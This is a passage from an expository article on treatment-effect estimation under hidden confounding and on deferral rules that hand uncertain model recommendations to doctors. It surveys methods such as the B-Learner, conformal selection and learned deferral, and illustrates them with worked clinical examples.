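Here $\mu^1(x)$ is the average outcome among treated people, and $C^+(x)$ is the average of the best $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of their outcomes. The first term covers people who took the drug, whose average is known. The second covers those who didn't, and assumes they would have done as well on the drug as $\Gamma$ allows. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 24) = 19.8 days.

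The B-Learner can estimate these quantities with any machine-learning method. It then calculates a stand-in for each person's bound, correcting for errors in the first estimates, and trains a second model to predict the stand-ins from people's characteristics. At $\Gamma = 1$, the stand-in becomes the standard "doubly robust" one for a treatment effect, which combines an outcome model with the propensity score. If the estimate of where the best outcomes begin is wrong, the interval tends to be too wide, which is safer than too narrow.

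Oprescu and colleagues ran about 400 simulations of IHDP with marital status hidden, and plotted the recommendation error rate against the deferral rate. A B-Learner built from random forests did better than the kernel method. A B-Learner built from neural networks and the 2021 method did best, with very similar results.

The neural B-Learner used the same networks and settings as the 2021 method, so the similar curves suggest that sharper intervals make little difference to which recommendations are withheld. We would expect this if most intervals shrink by about the same proportion. For normally distributed outcomes and a propensity of 50%, the 2021 interval is about 1% wider than the sharp one at $\Gamma = 2$ and 5% wider at $\Gamma = 4$. Sharpness matters more to a clinic that fixes $\Gamma$ and defers every patient whose interval includes zero, because wider intervals then mean more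 deferrals.

The repetition only partly supports the 2021 result. To save computing time, Oprescu and colleagues trained no ensembles, so they did not repeat the comparison that showed the value of disagreement between networks. They also used the same children and the same hidden characteristic, and two of them, Jesson and Shalit, co-wrote the 2021 paper. A test with a different hidden characteristic would add more than further simulations with the same one.

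On real data, the intervals show how many people a clinic or agency would defer at each $\Gamma$, but there is no error rate to plot against that deferral rate because nobody knows the true effects. Oprescu and colleagues applied the B-Learner to a US survey of 9,915 people to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects financial assets. Earlier studies that assumed no hidden confounding had found a strong positive effect. At $\Gamma = 1.2$, most people's intervals were still entirely above zero. At $\Gamma = 1.8$, the lower end was negative for about half of them, so a rule that defers when the interval includes zero would defer roughly half.

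### Confounding that the model creates

Hidden confounding can also arise when a model discards a confounder that was recorded. Many networks that estimate treatment effects, including TARNet, first condense a person's characteristics into a few features. If the clinic recorded severity but the network discards it at this step, the estimate is biased just as if nobody had recorded it. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses the marginal sensitivity model to calculate how large this bias could be.

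Here $\Gamma$ can be estimated from the data, because the lost information is still in the records. Melnychuk and colleagues estimate one propensity score from all the characteristics and another from the condensed features. For each person, they set $\Gamma$ to the largest ratio between the odds of treatment implied by the two scores among people with nearly the same condensed features. The resulting intervals are conservative, because $\Gamma$ also rises when the network discards information that affects only who gets treated, even though losing that information causes no bias.

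Their policy recommends treatment if the whole interval is above zero, recommends no treatment if it is all below zero, and defers otherwise. They compare the original network's error rate on everyone with the policy's error rate on the people it doesn't defer. They do this for ten versions of such networks, with different numbers of features, on three datasets: a simulation, IHDP, and a set of handwritten digits that Jesson and colleagues had built to study hidden confounding. No confounder was missing from the data this time.

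The error rate fell in 93 of the 100 combinations. TARNet's error rate fell from 9.8% to 6.1% with two features in the simulation, and from 2.9% to 0.6% with ten features on IHDP. Five of the seven increases came from one network that strongly forces the features of treated and untreated people to look alike. Its error rate rose from 16% to 35% on the digits with seven features. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute its poor results on IHDP to this excessive balancing and the small sample.

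Random deferral leaves the expected error rate unchanged, so a fall from 9.8% to 6.1% shows that the network was wrong more often about the people the policy withheld than about the rest. But the two error rates alone do not show how well the policy chose whom to withhold. An almost perfect ranking could produce this fall by withholding 4% of people, if the network was wrong about all of them. A mediocre ranking could produce it by withholding half of all people, if the network was wrong about 14% of those withheld, but this would send an expert more than ten times as many cases.

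Melnychuk and colleagues report deferral rates separately and find that they do not rise too much. But an error rate and a deferral rate together give only one point on a network's deferral-rate curve. If one network defers 10% of people and another defers 30%, we can't tell from their error rates which has the better intervals, because the second might do worse than the first if it also deferred only 10%. A single point also doesn't show whether deferring more people would reduce the error further or start to remove correct recommendations.

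The same intervals could produce a full curve. An evaluator could raise every person's estimated $\Gamma$ to a common power, increase that power from zero, and defer people in the order in which their intervals first reach zero. Ranking the same network's estimates by variance would give a second curve to compare with the first at every deferral rate.

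## From a curve to a deferral rule on real data

All the deferral-rate curves for treatment effects so far come from simulated outcomes, because the true effects are unknown for real patients. To test a deferral rule on its own patients, a clinic has to estimate the error or measure something else.

### Evaluation without known effects

A randomised trial rules out hidden confounding, so the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients in the retained set is a sound estimate of the average treatment effect in that set. The clinic can compare this with the model's average estimate for the same patients. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that is three days too high for half of the patients and three days too low for the rest would pass this check. Trials are also often small and may exclude the patients a deferral rule is meant for, such as people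 over eighty.

To check individual estimates, the clinic needs a stand-in for each patient's effect. The doubly robust stand-in used earlier for average effects, which combines an outcome model with the propensity score, also works with ordinary records. Call it $\phi$. If there is no hidden confounding and at least one of the two models is right, its average among people with characteristics $x$ is the true CATE. But each stand-in is very noisy. Lu and colleagues show what happens when it replaces the true effect in the squared error:

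$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CATE}}(x) - \phi\right)^2 \mid x\right] = \left(\widehat{\mathrm{CATE}}(x) - \mathrm{CATE}(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\phi \mid x)$$

Suppose a patient's number of good days has a month-to-month variance of 9, and half of the patients take the drug. The variance of the stand-in is then 36, so a model with a mean squared error of 2 appears to have one of 38. Measuring that error with a standard error of 0.5 would take more than 10,000 retained patients.

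The extra variance differs between patients, and it is 100 for those with a 10% chance of getting the drug. A score that ranks these patients as most uncertain will therefore lower the measured error as predictions are withheld, even if their estimates are as accurate as anyone else's. If the extra variance were the same for everyone, it would raise the whole curve without changing its shape.

Lu and colleagues therefore estimate the variance and subtract only part of the estimate. They compute it from the same squared differences, which by the equation above also contain the model's error, so subtracting the full estimate could remove the error they want to measure. They subtract 65% of it in one experiment and 15% in another, where overlap is poor and the outcomes have extreme values.

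A clinic can also leave individual effects aside and estimate how patients would fare if they followed the model's recommendations. Gutman and colleagues estimate this "policy value" for $n$ patients as

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted outcome under the recommended treatment and $y_i$ is the patient's actual outcome. The weight $w_i$ is zero if the patient got the other treatment, and otherwise one divided by the estimated probability of the treatment received. The second term corrects the predictions using the outcomes of patients who got the recommended treatment.

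Gutman and colleagues advise varying how much uncertainty the rule accepts, and recording the share of patients deferred and the policy value among the rest. This is the closest a clinic can come to a deferral-rate curve on its own records. The clinic should subtract from each policy value the average outcome that the remaining patients had under their doctors. Otherwise, a rule that defers the most severely ill will seem to improve the recommendations only because healthier patients remain.

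The estimate can be badly wrong if it relies on the weights alone. In simulations by Gutman and colleagues, where lower values were better, a policy that followed the majority vote of several models had a true value of −0.339. The weights alone gave an estimate of −0.795, better than the best possible policy's value of −0.524. Adding the predicted outcomes changed the estimate to −0.372. The predictions should come from a different model than the recommendations, because otherwise the same errors will affect both the recommendations and their evaluation.

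Hidden confounding can make all of these checks misleading unless the data come from a randomised trial. In the migraine example with unrecorded severity, the stand-ins would average −2 days although the drug adds four, and the estimated policy value would favour a model that never recommends the drug.

### Choosing a deferral rate from costs

With a reliable curve, the clinic still has to choose a point on it. Chow's rule is to withhold the model's recommendation if its expected harm is greater than the fallback's.

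Suppose the fallback is a doctor who chooses the wrong treatment for 15% of patients, regardless of how uncertain the model is about them. The model is wrong for 12% of patients overall. The table shows what happens as the clinic defers more patients to the doctor, a tenth at a time, starting with those the model is most uncertain about.

| Deferral rate | Model's error rate in the tenth just withheld | Error rate on the retained set | Error rate for all patients |
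|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 45% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| 70% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 13.5% |

The best deferral rate is 30%, although the error on the retained set keeps falling after that. Deferring the fourth most uncertain tenth of patients would add errors, because the model is wrong for 10% of them and the doctor would be wrong for 15%. At a deferral rate of 90%, the retained recommendations are almost all correct, but more patients get the wrong treatment than if the clinic had deferred nobody.

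The generalised risk makes this calculation simple, because it already counts the model's mistakes as a share of all patients. If the doctor's error rate is $h$, the error rate for everyone at deferral rate $d$ is

$$J(d) = R_{\text{gen}}(d) + h\,d$$

At a 30% deferral rate, this is 2.5% + 0.15 × 30% = 7.0%. $h$ can also include the doctor's time. If the time spent on each deferral counts as much as a tenth of a wrong treatment, $h$ rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and the best deferral rate falls to 20%.

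Doctors may also struggle with the cases that are hard for the model. If they were wrong on half of the most uncertain tenth of cases, the clinic should keep the model's recommendations for those cases, even though they are poor. The ideal order for deferral depends on the difference between the model's expected error and the doctor's, but an uncertainty score measures only the model's.

For treatment effects, the clinic would rather count good days lost than mistakes. Of the two patients, the first had an estimated gain of eight days, with a standard deviation of three, and the second had an estimated gain of half a day, with a standard deviation of one. If the estimates are normally distributed, recommending the drug loses an expected 0.004 days for the first patient and 0.2 days for the second. If doctors' choices lose 0.1 days on average for such patients, the clinic should defer only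 the second patient.

This calculation needs calibrated uncertainty estimates, and a deferral-rate curve cannot check whether they are calibrated. If the model reported half the correct standard deviation for every patient, the second patient's expected loss would appear to be 0.04 days, and the clinic would wrongly keep the recommendation.

### Measuring what deferral changes

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, analyse deferral as a causal treatment. Its effect on the deferred cases is the human's accuracy on them minus the model's. In the table above, the model is wrong for 31.7% of the patients deferred at a rate of 30%. A doctor who is wrong for 15% of them therefore raises accuracy on these patients by 16.7 percentage points. Because only 30% of patients are deferred, accuracy over all patients rises by five points.

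They tested seven deferral systems on one synthetic and four real datasets, and analysed the most accurate system on each. On a set of small photographs, deferring the top 10% of cases raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 26.5 points, while deferring every case raised it by 1.9. On galaxy images, the model was more accurate than the humans, and deferring more than 30% of cases reduced accuracy on the deferred cases. On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on the deferred images of men by 26 points. The gains for women were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

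This calculation requires the model's answers for the deferred cases, which a commercial supplier may not reveal. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) shows that an evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy on all cases if the model answers a random selection of the cases it would normally abstain on. If the model always abstains on certain cases, the evaluator can't make this estimate, because the hidden answers for those cases could be arbitrarily bad.

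Palomba and colleagues offer a way around this for cases near the threshold. Cases just below it get the model's answer, and cases just above it get the human's. If the model would be about as accurate on one side as on the other, and so would the human, a jump in accuracy at the threshold is the effect of deferring there. If there is no jump, the threshold is about right, as in the table, where the model's error rate passes 15% between the third and fourth tenths. Most of the estimated jumps on the real datasets were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

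A clinic could use the same design with patients' outcomes. If patients just below the threshold follow the model's recommendation and those just above it follow the doctor's choice, the clinic can compare their good days without knowing anyone's true effect. Hidden confounding is less of a threat because the score alone decides who is deferred. But the clinic would have to start using the rule first, and it would learn little about patients far from the threshold.

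### A rule on hospital records

Gutman and colleagues applied their framework to patients admitted with heart failure who then developed a kidney injury. Diuretics remove excess fluid but can strain the kidneys, and there are no clear guidelines on whether to lower the dose. The model recommends either lowering the dose or keeping it the same or higher. The outcome is how far creatinine, a marker of kidney function, returns to its level at admission, with 100% meaning a full return.

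Their rule defers when a hospital stay falls outside the propensity limits or when the effect's uncertainty interval includes zero. The propensity limits excluded 13% of stays in the test set, and the interval condition added another 139, for a total of 39% deferred. The interval did not account for statistical uncertainty and allowed for only very weak hidden confounding, with a $\Gamma$ of about 1.11. A hidden factor of that strength could move a patient's chance of treatment from 50% to only 52.5%, yet the interval included zero for about 30% of the stays within the propensity limits.

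The main results use only the propensity limits, so they do not test what the interval adds. The estimated average return to baseline was 45.8% for a policy based on ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) and 40.9% for one based on decision trees, compared with 22.1% under the doctors. The ridge regression policy beat the doctors in 9,972 of 10,000 bootstrap samples, and the decision tree policy did so in 9,850.

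Those were the two best of nine learned policies on the same test data, so their advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated. One of the nine, based on BART, did slightly worse than the doctors. Lowering everyone's dose would have achieved an estimated 37.6%, and neither of the two best policies was significantly better than that. The case for a model rests partly on readmissions for heart failure within 30 days. Lowering every dose led to more estimated readmissions than current care, while the tree-based policy led to fewer. Gutman and colleagues regard a clinical trial comparing care with and without the recommendations as the ultimate test.

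### Learning when to defer

A developer can train a model to defer instead of setting a threshold on an uncertainty score. In this approach, called "learned deferral", the model can hand over a case as one of its possible answers, and training assigns a penalty to doing so. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two such methods with five uncertainty scores. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, on the images that were not deferred.

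Both learned methods deferred the right images at low deferral rates, but their performance declined at rates of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Small changes in the cost setting caused large changes in the deferral rate, and each new setting required retraining. One method had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

Accuracy rose as more images were deferred, as intended, for three of the uncertainty scores, but it fell steadily for dropout. The best results came from SWAG, which draws models from a normal distribution fitted to the network's weights during training. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, only SWAG and a Bayesian neural network still behaved as expected. They also tried photographs from a different camera, but every model classified these too poorly for a test of deferral to make sense.

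Many of the uncertainty scores were bunched close to zero, so lowering the threshold slightly sometimes made the deferral rate jump, until the model deferred every image. For the Bayesian network, usable thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Setting thresholds by rank on held-out images would give a smooth curve, but the deferral rule would still be unstable. If 40% of patients have scores between 0.00010 and 0.00012, a tiny shift in the scores after deployment could send all of those patients to the doctor.

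The study covers one dataset and two learned methods. Training also used a fixed penalty for deferral instead of doctors' actual answers, so the study does not test the main potential advantage of learned deferral, which is that a model can learn which cases doctors handle badly.

*When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) applies this advantage to treatment decisions under hidden confounding. The method starts from the best and worst average outcomes each treatment could have, given a limit on confounding. The penalty for recommending a treatment is the best case for the alternative minus the worst case for the recommended treatment. In one version of the method, the penalty for deferring is the best case for the treatment the doctor did not choose minus the patient's actual outcome.

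Suppose a group of patients could average 14 to 20 good days with a drug and 12 to 16 without it. The effect could be anywhere from −2 to 8 days, so a rule that defers whenever the interval includes zero would defer all of them. The worst-case loss from recommending the drug is 16 − 14 = 2 good days. Patients who took it averaged 17 good days and the others averaged 14, so the worst-case loss from deferring is 16 − 17 = −1 day for those who took it and 20 − 14 = 6 days for the others. If doctors gave the drug to 20% of the group, the loss from deferring averages 4.6 days, which is more than 2, so the model should recommend the drug. If they gave it to 80%, the loss averages 0.4 days, so the model should leave the choice to the doctors.

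Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that, under certain assumptions about the estimated bounds, the combined system does better than either the doctors or the model alone. A deferral-rate curve does not guarantee this, because it does not include the doctors' results.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that the penalty for deferring depends on each patient's observed outcome, so one lucky month can change what the model learns. They train the model to defer with a probability that depends on how much the ranges for the two treatments overlap, and report better results than earlier methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. Their training target is less noisy, but it ignores how good the doctors' choices are. If the two ranges stay the same, so does the target, whether doctors use the drug for 20% of patients or 80%. Both methods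 also assume that doctors will keep acting as they did in the records, although they may decide differently once they know a model has deferred.

When there are more than two treatments, a model can partly defer by recommending a set of them, as in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026). For example, it could rule out one of three drugs and leave the doctor to choose between the other two.

### Limiting the share of bad estimates in advance

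A deferral-rate curve describes the errors on a past test set. The selection procedure of Lu and colleagues instead sets a limit in advance on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad estimates in the retained set. It builds on conformal selection, which Jin and Candès (2022) developed in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for tasks such as shortlisting job candidates, where the true outcomes of past cases are known. Lu and colleagues adapted conformal selection to treatment effects by using the corrected stand-ins to decide which past estimates were bad.

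Suppose the clinic calls an estimate bad if it is off by at least two days. It sets aside 999 past patients for calibration and gives every patient, past or new, a score that predicts how large the error in their estimate will be. If four calibration patients with bad estimates have scores no higher than a new patient's, her p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999) = 0.005. A low p-value means few bad estimates in the calibration set look as reliable as hers.

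With 100 new patients and a limit of 10%, the clinic sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times 0.001. If that is the 30th p-value, the clinic retains the estimates for the first 30 patients and defers the other 70. On average, at most 10% of the retained estimates should be bad.

The guarantee for treatment effects holds only as the amount of data grows, and it assumes overlap, no hidden confounding, and new patients from the same population as the calibration patients. In a finite sample, the stand-ins will put some calibration patients on the wrong side of the two-day tolerance. Lu and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most the chosen limit plus the number of new patients times the expected share of such mislabelled cases. With a limit of 0.1, 100 new patients and 1% mislabelled, this bound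 is 0.1 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.1, which is uninformative because a rate cannot exceed 1. The method kept the rate near or below the limit in most of their simulations, but they could not check the rate on real data from a US job-training programme because the true effects are unknown.

The limit also applies only to the number of bad estimates, not their size, and even a method that defers every patient would meet it. A clinic with a small randomised trial could train its model on ordinary records and use only the trial patients for calibration. Hidden confounding would then not bias the calibration, provided the trial patients resemble the ones the clinic will treat.
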